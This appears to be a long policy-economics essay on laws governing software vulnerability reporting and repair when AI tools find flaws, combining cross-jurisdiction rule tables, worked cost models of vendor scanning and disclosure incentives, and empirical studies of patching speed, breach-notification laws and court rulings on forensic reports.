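Suppose that an AI tool finds a flaw in an internet-connected product already on sale, and the vendor's engineers confirm it on 14 December 2026. An outsider could use the flaw to take total control and could automate the attack, but nobody has done so. For the US safety laws, the product is a heater, a car or an insulin pump, and the flaw could injure someone. In the rows for Directive 26-04 and FedRAMP, the flaw affects a system that the agency or provider runs. In the directive's row, the vendor has also published the flaw and a fix.

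| Rule | What starts the duty | Deadline for this flaw | Who is told | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Vendor learns of attacks | None yet; 24 hours once attacks are known | National response team and ENISA | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, from December 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, repair | Vendor finds a flaw in a product supplied from 11 December 2027 | None for this product | Users, once an update is out | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
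| EU Product Liability Directive | A person suffers damage | None | Nobody, unless a court orders disclosure | Compensation |
| UK rules on connected consumer devices | An outsider reports a flaw | None, since the maker found it | The person who reported it | £10 million or 4% of revenue |
| US law on business software sold to private buyers | No general reporting duty | None | Nobody | Damages after an attack, usually capped by the licence |
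| China's 2021 regulation | Vendor discovers or hears of a flaw | 2 days | MIIT | CNY 500,000 under the 2021 rules |
| US consumer goods | Information pointing to a substantial risk of injury | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | Consumer Product Safety Commission | $17.15 million in civil penalties; prosecution |
| US vehicles | Carmaker determines, or should have determined, that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | NHTSA, then owners | About $139 million |
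| US medical devices | Maker starts a repair to reduce a health risk | 10 working days, or the FDA's 30-day and 60-day alternative | FDA, or customers and a threat-sharing group | Seizure, court orders, civil penalties |
| Directive 26-04 | Agency finds the flaw on its system, or CISA lists it as exploited | 3 days to repair | CISA, through the dashboard | No fine |
| FedRAMP rules for cloud services | Provider finds the flaw in its service | At least as fast as Directive 26-04 | FedRAMP and federal customers | Loss of certification |

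## Economic models of when vendors look, fix and disclose

Vendors face higher costs for knowing about flaws when a duty begins at discovery, and for leaving them unfixed when they are liable for attacks. Economists have modelled how a company that minimises its own costs would respond to each rule. Their conclusions differ mostly because they assume different things about who pays for undiscovered flaws, how likely outsiders are to find them and what a vendor can afford to repair.

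### A product with 100 flaws

Suppose a business program contains 100 flaws that nobody has found. Each has a 5 per cent chance in a given year of causing $1 million of harm, so the expected annual harm is $50,000 per flaw and $5 million in total. An AI scan costs the vendor $50,000 and finds 80 of the flaws. Each repair costs $20,000.

The scan and the repairs would cost $1.65 million and prevent $4 million of harm, so a vendor liable for all the harm would go ahead. But suppose its licence limits its liability to 10 per cent of the harm from flaws it did not know about, while a court would make it pay in full for flaws it had confirmed and left unfixed. This "knowledge rule" is a rough version of American law, where a saved finding can support a gross negligence claim that the licence may not block.

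Under the knowledge rule, a vendor that does not scan expects to pay $500,000. A vendor that scans pays $1.75 million: $50,000 for the scan, $1.6 million for 80 repairs and $100,000 for its share of the harm from the 20 flaws the scan missed. Not scanning therefore saves the vendor $1.25 million and leaves its customers with $4.5 million of expected harm.

| What the vendor pays for | Cost if it does not scan | Cost if it scans |
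|---|---|---|
| 10% of harm from unknown flaws, all harm from known ones (knowledge rule) | $0.5 million | $1.75 million |
| All harm, known or not (full liability) | $5 million | $2.65 million |
| 10% of all harm, known or not | $0.5 million | $0.55 million, with no repairs |

Under the flat 10 per cent share, a repair costs the vendor $20,000 and saves it only $5,000, so it would not fix even the flaws it knew about. The knowledge rule makes the vendor fix any flaw it learns of, but gives it no reason to look for flaws. If every other figure stayed the same, scanning would save the vendor money once it bore more than about 41 per cent of the harm from unknown flaws.

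The result also depends on how far ahead the vendor plans, because a repair lasts while an unfixed flaw can cause harm every year. If the expected harm continued at the same rate, a vendor under the knowledge rule would recover the cost of scanning and repair in a little over four years. The vendor therefore has a reason to scan a program it intends to sell for another decade, but not one it plans to stop supporting next year.

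### Liability and the incentive to learn about risk

The advantage of full liability in this example illustrates a more general result in Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. In this model, a company does not know how dangerous its activity is but can pay to find out. Under strict liability, it bears the full cost of its ignorance, so it spends the socially optimal amount on both information and precautions.

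Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care, so the result depends on how courts define enough care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, note that Shavell compared several versions of the rule. In the example, a court might ask only whether the vendor acted sensibly on what it knew. A vendor that never scanned would then owe nothing, while one that scanned would have to spend $1.6 million on repairs to avoid liability.

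A court might instead ask what a careful vendor would have found out. Because $1.65 million of scanning and repairs could have prevented $4 million of harm, the court would hold a vendor that did not scan liable for the $4 million, which would make scanning the cheaper choice. The tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lost on similar reasoning. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argue that negligence rules can lead companies to gather too much information, because a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm that still occurs.

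Shavell's results assume that the company has no insurance and is indifferent to risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop both assumptions and find that a company may then prefer not to know, even under strict liability. Suppose a small vendor that knows nothing about its flaws can buy insurance for $600,000 a year. If it investigated, its insurance and precautions would cost either $200,000 or $900,000, with both equally likely. The average is $50,000 lower, because a vendor that knows its flaws can direct its effort better, but a cautious owner may still prefer the certain $600,000. Insurers that raise premiums after a claim restore some of the incentive to investigate.

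Strict liability can also distort testing when a company can hide the results. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, examines harm that nobody could have known about until it had hurt some customers. A seller that must compensate those customers has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can fix or withdraw a bad product before the public notices. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. The Illumina case, which a former director brought, suggests that software vendors have grounds to fear such leaks.

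In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte find that a company that pays for only part of the harm may learn too little about its product, but may also spend too much on learning. Most business-software vendors pay for only part of the harm, so their position is closer to the knowledge rule than to full liability.

### When forced disclosure reduces testing

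A vendor that pays little for harm may still lose sales if buyers learn that its product is risky. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) examine how a duty to publish test results affects a company's decision to test. In their model, each company can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. The cost varies between companies, and buyers can't see whether a company has paid it.

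If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good test results and withhold bad ones. Buyers are only somewhat suspicious of companies that publish nothing, because some of those companies never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, a company that tests must publish even a bad result, so testing is worth less to it.

Suppose a product is equally likely to cause no harm or $40 of harm per unit. The vendor would earn $2.5 million if buyers knew the product was harmless, $1.6 million if they expected $20 of harm per unit, and $0.9 million if they knew it caused $40.

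- **Mandatory disclosure:** A vendor that does not test earns $1.6 million. One that tests earns $2.5 million or $0.9 million, an average of $1.7 million. The test is worth $100,000 to it.
- **Voluntary disclosure:** Buyers assume that a silent vendor's product causes $30 of harm, which is correct on average if two-thirds of vendors have tested. A silent vendor earns $1.225 million. One that tests earns either that or $2.5 million, so the test is worth $637,500.

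A vendor whose test would cost $300,000 therefore tests if it may keep a bad result quiet, but not if it must publish. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure keeps buyers away from products that companies know to be harmful, while voluntary disclosure reveals more good results. They could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

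Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes more firmly in favour of mandatory disclosure by sellers, because sellers who are free to keep silent gather too much information. This happens in the numerical case, where a test result that only helps buyers decide whether to buy is worth at most $200,000 to society, so a vendor that spends $300,000 on the test wastes money. A software scan is also useful because the vendor can repair the flaws it finds. The scan and repairs in the 100-flaw example have a net benefit of $2.35 million, so a rule that discourages scanning does far more damage there.

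The disclosure rule can have an even stronger effect when testing costs nothing, as in Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Without a rule, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish. When a rule forces sellers to publish any result they have, buyers can infer that a silent, law-abiding seller has not tested. The seller can then choose not to test, and buyers end up with less information.

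Cheap AI scanning brings software closer to the Matthews and Postlewaite case, in which sellers can test quality at no cost. But their mechanism depends on buyers drawing conclusions from a seller's silence, which buyers of business software rarely do. Nearly every large program has flaws, so buyers learn little from one vendor's published count unless competitors publish theirs too.

Both disclosure models cover publication to buyers, whereas China's two-day rule and the EU's reporting duty send reports to authorities. A confidential report does not directly reduce sales, but it takes up engineers' time, may attract a regulator's attention and creates a copy that someone could steal. Like lost sales, these burdens can discourage scanning, but the models don't show how large they are.

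Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the government can at least sometimes find out whether a company has the information it must disclose. They add that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, because disclosure could then no longer discourage testing. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires both testing and disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell's examples show how testing rules can fall short. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but no longer. A rule that required "a scan" without specifying its quality would leave a similar gap.

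In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure doesn't matter under strict liability, because buyers know they will be compensated and don't need to know the risk. If customers can protect themselves, the company gains from telling them that a risk is high, since their precautions reduce the harm it pays for. A software vendor that paid for its customers' losses would likewise want them to install patches quickly and would have little reason to fix flaws silently. Polinsky and Shavell point out that customers would also need a reason to take care, such as losing compensation if they did not. The EU's Product Liability Directive partly provides such a reason.

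### When outsiders search the same code

Now suppose that outside researchers also look for flaws in the 100-flaw example. With probability *q* they find the same 80 flaws and report them, and the vendor must then repair them in a hurry at $30,000 each. Under the knowledge rule, if the researchers succeed, a vendor that has not scanned pays $2.4 million for the rushed repairs and $100,000 for the 20 flaws that remain hidden, or $2.5 million in total. If the researchers fail, it pays $500,000 as before. Its expected cost is therefore $0.5 million plus $2 million times *q*.

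Scanning costs $1.75 million regardless of what outsiders do, so it pays once *q* exceeds 62.5 per cent. Outside searches can therefore supply much of the incentive that weak liability does not. *q* is probably above that threshold for the widely used products that Project Zero and Anthropic examine, but it may be far below it for a billing system used by 40 hospitals.

Under full liability, scanning costs a vendor less than waiting at any value of *q*, but reports from outsiders reduce the advantage. If outsiders are certain to report the flaws, a vendor that waits for them pays $3.4 million, against $2.65 million if it scans. The waiting vendor saves the price of the scan but pays for rushed repairs and still bears the harm from the 20 hidden flaws.

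Under the knowledge rule, a vendor that does not scan saves $200,000 for each ten-point fall in *q*, so it has a reason to keep researchers away, for example by threatening to sue them or by hiding how the product works. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models who keeps searching when a vendor does this.

In Park and Park's model, well-meaning hackers report the flaws they find, and malicious ones exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses which system to examine, and only closed systems have an inspection cost. Both groups have the same range of skill, but a malicious hacker tends to gain more from a discovery.

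Suppose examining a closed program costs $100,000 in effort. A researcher who expects a $50,000 reward will not look. A criminal who could sell the flaw for $500,000 may well find it worthwhile, partly because fewer rivals are looking. Keeping the code secret therefore reduces the number of searchers but increases the share who are criminals.

Park and Park model two hackers who can inspect an open system or a closed one. They prove that whoever finds a flaw is more likely to be malicious if the system is closed, provided that a malicious hacker's reward is at least twice the cost of inspecting the closed system. If inspection costs more than half the reward, both hackers may stay with the open system, and secrecy then protects the closed one.

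The larger model has many hackers and many systems. Once there are enough hackers, and if very large rewards are more common among malicious hackers, an attacker is more likely to find the flaw first in any closed system than in any open one. The number of hackers per system need not be large. If an average of five hackers from a large pool choose a system, the chance that nobody chooses it is below 1 per cent.

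The proof requires that some well-meaning hackers can inspect open systems for free. Park and Park say the result may not hold if everyone has to pay something. The model also ends when a flaw is discovered, so it does not cover whether the vendor repairs the flaw or customers install the patch. Park and Park expect AI to strengthen their conclusion if slow repairs discourage researchers from reporting flaws, or if AI makes flaws easier for criminals to use. AI could also weaken it by making closed programs almost as cheap to inspect as open ones, since the whole difference between the two in the model comes from the cost of inspection.

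In the 100-flaw example, the 5 per cent chance of harm may rise when the vendor discourages researchers. Under the knowledge rule, the vendor would bear only a tenth of that increase.

### Disclosure deadlines

Researchers who report a flaw can also influence when the vendor repairs it by threatening to publish. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled this pressure in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a public body sets a protected period during which the flaw stays private, and the vendor chooses when to release a patch. A faster patch costs more to develop, and the vendor bears only part of its customers' losses. It therefore patches later than is best for society, and the public body should usually shorten the protected period to make it patch sooner.

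Suppose a patch costs the vendor $8.1 million divided by the number of days it takes, so a 90-day patch costs $90,000 and a 30-day patch costs $270,000. While the flaw is private, attackers who find it independently cause $9,000 of harm a day, of which the vendor bears $1,000. Publication raises the harm to $81,000 a day, of which the vendor bears $9,000. A patch ends the harm.

| Publication deadline | Day the vendor releases the patch | Cost of the patch | Total harm | Patch and harm together |
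|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 90 days | 90 | $90,000 | $810,000 | $900,000 |
| 60 days | 60 | $135,000 | $540,000 | $675,000 |
| 30 days | 30 | $270,000 | $270,000 | $540,000 |
| 10 days | 30 | $270,000 | $1,710,000 | $1,980,000 |

For any deadline between 30 and 90 days, the vendor releases the patch on the day of the deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu also find that the patch and publication of the flaw sometimes come at the same time. Shortening the deadline helps until it matches the shortest patching time the vendor finds worthwhile. Beyond that point, the vendor does not work any faster, and customers spend 20 days exposed to a public flaw without a patch.

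AI changes two of the figures in this example. If it makes patches cheaper to write, the best deadline becomes shorter, which is part of Anthropic's reasoning for its 30-day period. If it makes rediscovery more likely, the harm during the private period rises, which also favours a shorter deadline. But if vendors receive many reports at once, each patch takes longer, and a uniform short deadline can leave vendors in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table.

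In Arora, Telang and Xu's analysis, a longer protected period does not always lead to better patches, although vendors often ask for more time because they say rushed patches are worse. If some customers can use a workaround, such as switching off a function, the public body can set an even shorter period. Those customers may shift some of the harm to others who have no workaround.

### Whether finding flaws makes anyone safer

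The deadline model assumes that someone has already reported a flaw. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla questioned whether searching for flaws does any good. When a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw, the vendor patches it and attackers learn of it, and they can then break into any unpatched machine. If nobody had looked, the flaw might have remained unknown. Searching helps only if attackers were likely to find the same flaw on their own, or if it noticeably reduces the number of flaws left to find.

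The 100-flaw example assumes that each flaw carries its own 5 per cent risk, so repairing 80 flaws removes 80 per cent of the harm. If the program instead had 10,000 flaws and attackers searched it at random until they found one they could use, repairing 80 would remove the first flaw they would have found less than 1 per cent of the time. Even then, they could search for another, so the vendor's $1.65 million would prevent almost no harm.

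Rescorla looked for evidence that programs run out of flaws but could not rule out that people found them at a constant rate. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter later found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's original code became less frequent over several years. OpenBSD's developers audit their code unusually thoroughly, so the result may not apply to an average commercial program.

AI tools weaken part of Rescorla's argument. Human experts with different habits might find different flaws in the same program, but attackers and defenders who use similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same ones. A defender who repairs those flaws first removes ones that attackers were about to find. AI also lets defenders search fast enough to reduce the supply of flaws in a program, if vendors can repair them as fast as defenders find them. But it also lets attackers turn a patch into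 an attack sooner, which increases the harm from disclosure that concerned Rescorla.

### Liability for losses, liability for patching, or standards

After a vendor releases a patch, customers still have to install it. In the 100-flaw example, a repair costs $20,000 and prevents $50,000 of harm if every customer installs it. If installations prevent less than 40 per cent of that harm, the repair costs more than it saves, even for a vendor under full liability.

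In *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (2011), Terrence August and Tunay Tunca build a model around customers' decisions about whether to buy a program and whether to install its patches. In the model, customers who do not install patches make attacks worse for everyone else. August and Tunca compare three policies: the vendor compensates customers for losses from attacks, the vendor pays some or all of their patching costs, or the government sets a minimum level of investment in security.

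Compensating customers for losses does not improve overall welfare in the short run, when the vendor can no longer improve the program's quality, because customers who expect compensation have less reason to install patches. In the longer run, compensation can lead the vendor to invest more in security, but only if zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before a patch exists, are unlikely enough.

The best policy also depends on how likely zero-day attacks are. If they are unlikely enough, a government standard can be better than either kind of liability. If they are more common and patches are cheap to install, it is best for the vendor to pay part of the installation costs.

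The model's division between attacks on patched flaws and zero-day attacks becomes hard to apply if attackers can turn a patch into an attack within hours, because customers then have little more time than they would in a zero-day attack. Attackers' growing use of patched flaws therefore does not clearly put 2026 in the first category, which favours standards such as those of the Cyber Resilience Act.

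August and Tunca's short-run result matters most for legacy products, because a liability rule cannot change how engineers wrote a program in 2009. But AI scanning now lets vendors find and remove flaws in code already in use, which they could not do cheaply in 2011. The conclusion that liability achieves little for existing software is therefore weaker than it was then.

### Reporting duties and limited repair capacity

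The effect of adding a reporting duty to the 100-flaw example depends on what triggers the duty. Suppose each report costs the vendor $10,000 in staff time and legal advice. If the vendor must report every flaw it knows about, scanning produces 80 reports and its cost under the knowledge rule rises from $1.75 million to $2.55 million. A vendor that does not scan pays nothing extra if nobody else finds the flaws. Outsiders would now need a 73 per cent chance of finding them, up from 62.5 per cent, before scanning saved the vendor money. Sistany credits Rescorla with the objection that a duty triggered by knowledge is a tax on looking for flaws.

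If the vendor must report only attacks, it expects five reports a year without a scan and one after scanning and repairing, so the duty now favours scanning by $40,000. The compliance specialist told Sistany that vendors would fix flaws early to avoid a 24-hour report, and was right about the direction of the incentive.

The incentive to avoid reports can be small. Repairing one flaw removes a 5 per cent annual chance of having to file a $10,000 report, which saves the vendor an expected $500 a year, but the repair costs $20,000. For the repair to pay for itself within a year, a report would have to cost the vendor $400,000. A report might cost that much if it led to an investigation or the loss of a large customer. For most flaws, the wish to avoid reports will be enough to prompt a repair only when the vendor already has other reasons to make one.

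Sistany's reply, that the incentive changes the order of repairs but not their number, applies even if reports are very expensive. Suppose the vendor's engineers can repair only 30 flaws a year. If it scans, it pays $50,000 for the scan and $600,000 for repairs. It also bears $2.5 million in full liability for the 50 known flaws it can't repair and $100,000 for the flaws the scan missed.

| Rule | Cost if it does not scan | Cost if it scans, unlimited repairs | Cost if it scans, 30 repairs a year |
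|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge rule | $0.5 million | $1.75 million | $3.25 million |
| Full liability | $5 million | $2.65 million | $4.15 million |

Under the knowledge rule, the limit makes scanning far less attractive, because a scan would pay only if outsiders had at least a 92 per cent chance of finding the flaws themselves. Under full liability, scanning is still worthwhile, but the limit cuts the saving from $2.35 million to $850,000.

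The limit also affects which scanner the vendor chooses. Under the knowledge rule, a $50,000 scan that found only 30 flaws would cost the vendor $1 million in total, against $3.25 million for the scan that finds 80. A vendor that must test its product by law would therefore prefer the weaker tool. Sistany finds the same problem with "coverage", the share of identified flaws that a company has repaired. The vendor with the better scanner repairs 30 of 80 flaws and scores 37.5 per cent, while the vendor with the weaker one repairs all 30 it finds and scores 100 per cent.

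A list of 50 confirmed, unrepaired flaws also creates a cost that the table leaves out. Sistany argues that such a list is worth more to an attacker than the source code, because someone has already found and checked the flaws.

Limited capacity also makes the order of repairs important. Suppose a vendor pays for none of the harm from attacks and only wants to avoid reports of them. Its scan finds 50 simple errors, each with an 8 per cent chance of an attack that does $500,000 of harm, and 30 design errors, each with a 2 per cent chance of one that does $4 million. The vendor will repair 30 simple errors, which avoids 2.4 expected reports and prevents $1.2 million of expected harm, rather than the 30 design errors, which would avoid only 0.6 expected reports but prevent $2.4 million of expected harm.

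Sistany concedes that this distortion could disappear if AI made outsiders equally likely to find every kind of flaw, since vendors would no longer gain by starting with the simple ones. That change would also raise the expected cost of the whole backlog at once, without adding engineers.

The limit of 30 repairs holds only in the short run, because a vendor can hire help. If contractors could repair the other 50 flaws for $40,000 each, the vendor would hire them, since each repair would save it $50,000. Scanning under the knowledge rule would then cost $2.75 million instead of $3.25 million, still well above the $500,000 cost of not scanning.

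Cheaper repairs would make a bigger difference than extra staff. If AI tools cut the cost of a repair below $4,375 and removed the limit on how many repairs vendors can make, scanning would pay even under the knowledge rule, so the rule would no longer deter vendors from looking for flaws. Research systems already produce plausible patches for more than 80 per cent of the flaws in some test collections. Sistany doubts that this will lower total costs enough, because those collections consist of flaws that someone has already located and can reproduce. Much of the cost of a repair also comes after writing the patch, from checking that it breaks nothing else, adapting it to older versions and fitting it into customers' upgrade schedules. Sistany knows of no published breakdown of repair costs that would settle the question, and accepts that the argument fails if writing patches is the main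 expense.

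## Statistical studies and interviews on disclosure laws

The dollar figures in the 100-flaw example are hypothetical, and few vendors have published their actual costs. Researchers have measured some of the behaviour that the economic models predict, though often in related settings, such as companies that lost customers' data or factories that inspected their own pollution. Nobody appears to have measured how hard software vendors search their own code before and after a law imposes duties concerning the flaws they find. The closest evidence is on how quickly vendors fix flaws they already know about.

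### Whether publication speeds up patches

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested the common belief that vendors patch sooner once a flaw is public. They combined early-2000s data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passed reports to vendors privately and usually published after 45 days. SecurityFocus was a website where researchers often published flaws at once.

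They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live under different treatments. Here, a flaw "survives" until its vendor releases a patch. The method estimates the chance that a vendor will release a patch on a given day if it hasn't yet, and how much publishing the flaw changes that chance. It can also use flaws that were still unpatched when the data ended, which a simple average of patch times would have to leave out.

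Publishing a flaw raised the daily chance of a patch nearly two and a half times. The conference version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), puts the increase at 137 per cent and estimates that instant publication brings a patch forward by almost 29 days. If the daily chance were constant, those two figures would imply an average wait of about 50 days without publication and 21 with it. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies.

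The study's weakness is that researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish. They may publish at once because a flaw is trivial, which would make publication look ineffective, or because attackers are already using it, which would make publication look more effective than it is. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the data Arora's team had shared and found that the raw curves contradicted the popular belief. The measured speed-up therefore seems to depend on the statistical adjustments for severity and type of vendor. These adjustments are reasonable but cannot cover everything a researcher knew when deciding to publish.

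Later work gives some support to the idea that outside pressure matters. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) also used survival analysis, with data from a government agency, vendors' websites and the US National Vulnerability Database. It found that vendors were quicker to patch flaws that let attackers read or alter data than flaws that only put a system out of action, and concluded that vendors react faster under legislative pressure. American privacy and accounting laws of the period did focus on leaked and falsified records, but vendors may have patched these flaws faster because customers cared more about them.

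Arora and Telang, with Chris Forman and Anand Nandkumar, found in another 2010 paper that vendors also patch a flaw sooner when more companies have it in their products. One company's patch reveals the flaw in the others' products. The supplier of an old billing system built entirely on its own code doesn't face this pressure.

Patches can also attract attackers. In a 2006 study, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks rose sharply after a vendor patched a previously unpublished flaw, then gradually declined. Fixing a flaw without announcing it would carry much the same risk.

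### Repair times under a fixed deadline

Ryan Schoen's 2022 post *A walk through Project Zero metrics* presents the Google team's own data on how vendors responded to its reports. Between 2019 and 2021 Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 351 of them (93 per cent) by the time of the post. The average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 67 in 2019 and 52 in 2021. In 2021 vendors needed a 14-day grace period for 14 per cent of flaws, and only one flaw remained unfixed after both the deadline and the grace period.

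The deadline model in the previous section predicts that a vendor will wait until the last permitted day. Microsoft took 83 days on average to fix a flaw, roughly as the model predicts, though its monthly release schedule also delays finished patches. The Linux developers averaged 25 days and Google 44, so something other than the deadline must have hurried them. Oracle averaged 109 days, but on only seven flaws.

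Project Zero had no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, and vendors were also building larger security teams and faster update systems in those years, so its figures can't establish how much of the improvement the deadline caused. Schoen warned that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as special cases because the threat of publication is real. Project Zero also worked mainly on products from some of the richest technology companies.

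Project Zero also sent out only about ten reports a month across all vendors. The record is good evidence that well-funded vendors can meet a 90-day deadline for a small number of serious reports, but it provides little evidence on whether a small vendor could meet a 30-day deadline after receiving dozens at once.

### Share prices after a disclosed flaw

Vendors might look for flaws earlier if disclosing one lowered their share price. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) examined 147 announcements about 18 vendors between 1999 and 2004, comparing each vendor's share price around the announcement with the price that general market movements would predict. The average vendor lost about 0.6 per cent of its value, or $0.86 billion.

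The loss was larger when the flaw was severe and when the vendor had no patch ready. It was no larger when an outsider found the flaw than when the vendor did. Investors therefore gave vendors a reason to have a patch ready before the news came out, but did not reward them for finding the flaw themselves.

The dollar figure reflects the size of the companies in the sample, which included very large ones such as Microsoft. The percentage is unlikely to hold today. If every announcement still cost 0.6 per cent, a vendor that disclosed 100 flaws in a year would lose about 45 per cent of its value, and large vendors now fix hundreds in a single update. Investors who see such updates every month have little reason to react to any one flaw. This fits the earlier point that buyers learn little from a single vendor's count.

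Studies of attacks on companies find similarly modest reactions. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* finds that share prices fall and trading rises when a company first discloses that hackers broke in, but only briefly. Yet the attacks affected companies' policies for up to five years. Managers may respond to an attack, or to the scrutiny that follows, long after investors have stopped reacting.

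### Breach-notification laws and identity theft

The best natural experiment on compulsory disclosure comes from American state laws that require companies to notify people whose personal data has been lost or stolen. California's law took effect first, in 2003, and other states adopted theirs at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, grouped by half-year to give 800 observations for the 50 states. Its model compared the change in each state after it passed a law with the change elsewhere at the same time, so neither a state's permanently high crime rate nor a nationwide trend could account for the result. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused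 by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. The estimate changed with the data and method. A 2008 version of the paper put the reduction at just under 2 per cent, and a later draft put it at 5.7 per cent.

Breach counts are an unreliable test of disclosure laws because, as Romanosky and colleagues explain in their draft, companies disclose more breaches once a law compels them to. A successful law could therefore appear to cause breaches. CVE counts have the same defect as a test of rules about software flaws, since a rule against silent fixes would raise them even if software became safer.

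Identity theft is an imperfect measure of the effect of disclosure laws. Victims often do not complain, and many don't know how the thief got their details. In one survey cited in the draft, 12 per cent traced the theft to their dealings with a company and 56 per cent did not know the cause. Which law applies also depends on the customer's home state, so an Oregon retailer with Californian customers had to obey California's law. If the retailer improved security for everyone, customers in states without a law would benefit too, and a comparison between states would understate the effect.

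It is also unclear whether companies or customers produced the result. Companies may have protected data better to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or customers who received letters may have frozen their credit reports. The difference matters for software because a notice about an unpatched flaw helps customers only if they can protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty function.

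Aniket Kesari later tested which parts of breach notification laws worked. According to his abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, he used a method called synthetic control. It compares each state that adopts a law with a combination of other states whose earlier rate of identity theft followed the same path, and measures how far the adopting state then departs from that combination. Kesari found that a basic duty to notify customers had a small effect, as did giving them a right to sue. A duty to notify the state's regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent.

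Kesari found that laws requiring companies to report even low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by about 4 per cent. This may be because people who receive too many harmless warnings stop reading them, a risk the legal scholar Fred Cate raised in 2005. The extra notices may also have prompted more victims to complain, in which case the rise would not represent more theft. Either way, the results support the European approach of sending early reports to authorities and limiting the reporting duty to flaws that attackers are using.

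Other researchers are less convinced that the laws work. In a working paper, Paul Vaaler and Brad Greenwood found no fall in breaches after states adopted the laws, though Romanosky's team distrusted breach counts as a measure. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". The supporters' main estimates are modest, and nobody has tested a comparable law about flaws in products.

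### Attacks that companies kept quiet

A disclosure law can work only if companies obey it even when disclosure is against their interests. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders later revealed. It counted an attack as withheld only if the company clearly knew about it before the outsider did.

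Companies that had withheld news of an attack lost about 3.6 per cent of their share value in the month it became known, compared with 0.7 per cent for companies that had disclosed it. The loss was 4.8 per cent when the company had withheld the news for at least 14 days. This suggests that managers disclose minor attacks and withhold serious ones.

Amir's team used a standard theory of disclosure to estimate when managers disclose attacks. Investors who suspect an attack already mark down a silent company's shares, so a manager gains by disclosing an attack that is less harmful than investors fear. The team calculated from the two price falls that managers disclose when investors already see about a 40 per cent likelihood of an attack. The calculation depends on an assumption about how losses from attacks are distributed.

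Part of the larger fall could be a penalty for hiding the attack rather than a reflection of its severity. The researchers tried to separate the two, partly by using the state where a company was incorporated to predict whether it would withhold, and got similar results. They could not study attacks that nobody outside the company discovered. Those may be the most common kind, so the study can show that companies withhold attacks but not how many they withhold.

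A follow-up by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) looked at whether managers sold shares before telling the public about an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on an undisclosed attack where state law clearly required the company to report it, and were inclined to trade where the duty depended more on their own judgement. This supports precise reporting triggers over tests such as the EU's "reasonable degree of certainty", which leave the first judgement to the vendor. But the evidence is indirect, because it concerns share dealing and attacks on a company's own systems, whereas a hidden product flaw exposes the vendor's customers first.

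### Court rulings on forensic reports

The studies above measure what companies told outsiders, but lawyers can also influence what a company writes down for itself. After an attack, a company usually hires a forensic firm to establish how the attackers got in. American law protects documents prepared because of expected litigation, in addition to communications covered by attorney-client privilege. Companies therefore often have their outside lawyers hire the forensic firm, hoping both protections will cover its report.

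In 2019 a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the forensic firm Mandiant to work under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant gave its report to the lawyers, who shared it with the bank's board and dozens of technical employees, among others. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank had hired Mandiant for similar work before the attack and had not shown that the report would have looked different without the prospect of a lawsuit.

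Other courts have reached different results on fairly similar facts.

| Case | Document | Could the company withhold it? | What weighed with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Report from an investigation for its lawyers | Yes | A separate investigation served the business |
| Experian, 2017 | Mandiant's report on a breach | Yes | Mandiant's earlier work was separate, and staff saw only a redacted version |
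| Premera, 2019 | Technology audits from 2013 and 2014, before its breach | No | Audits were a normal business function, even under a lawyer's supervision |
| Capital One, 2020 | Mandiant's report on the 2019 breach | No | Earlier contract for similar work, wide circulation |
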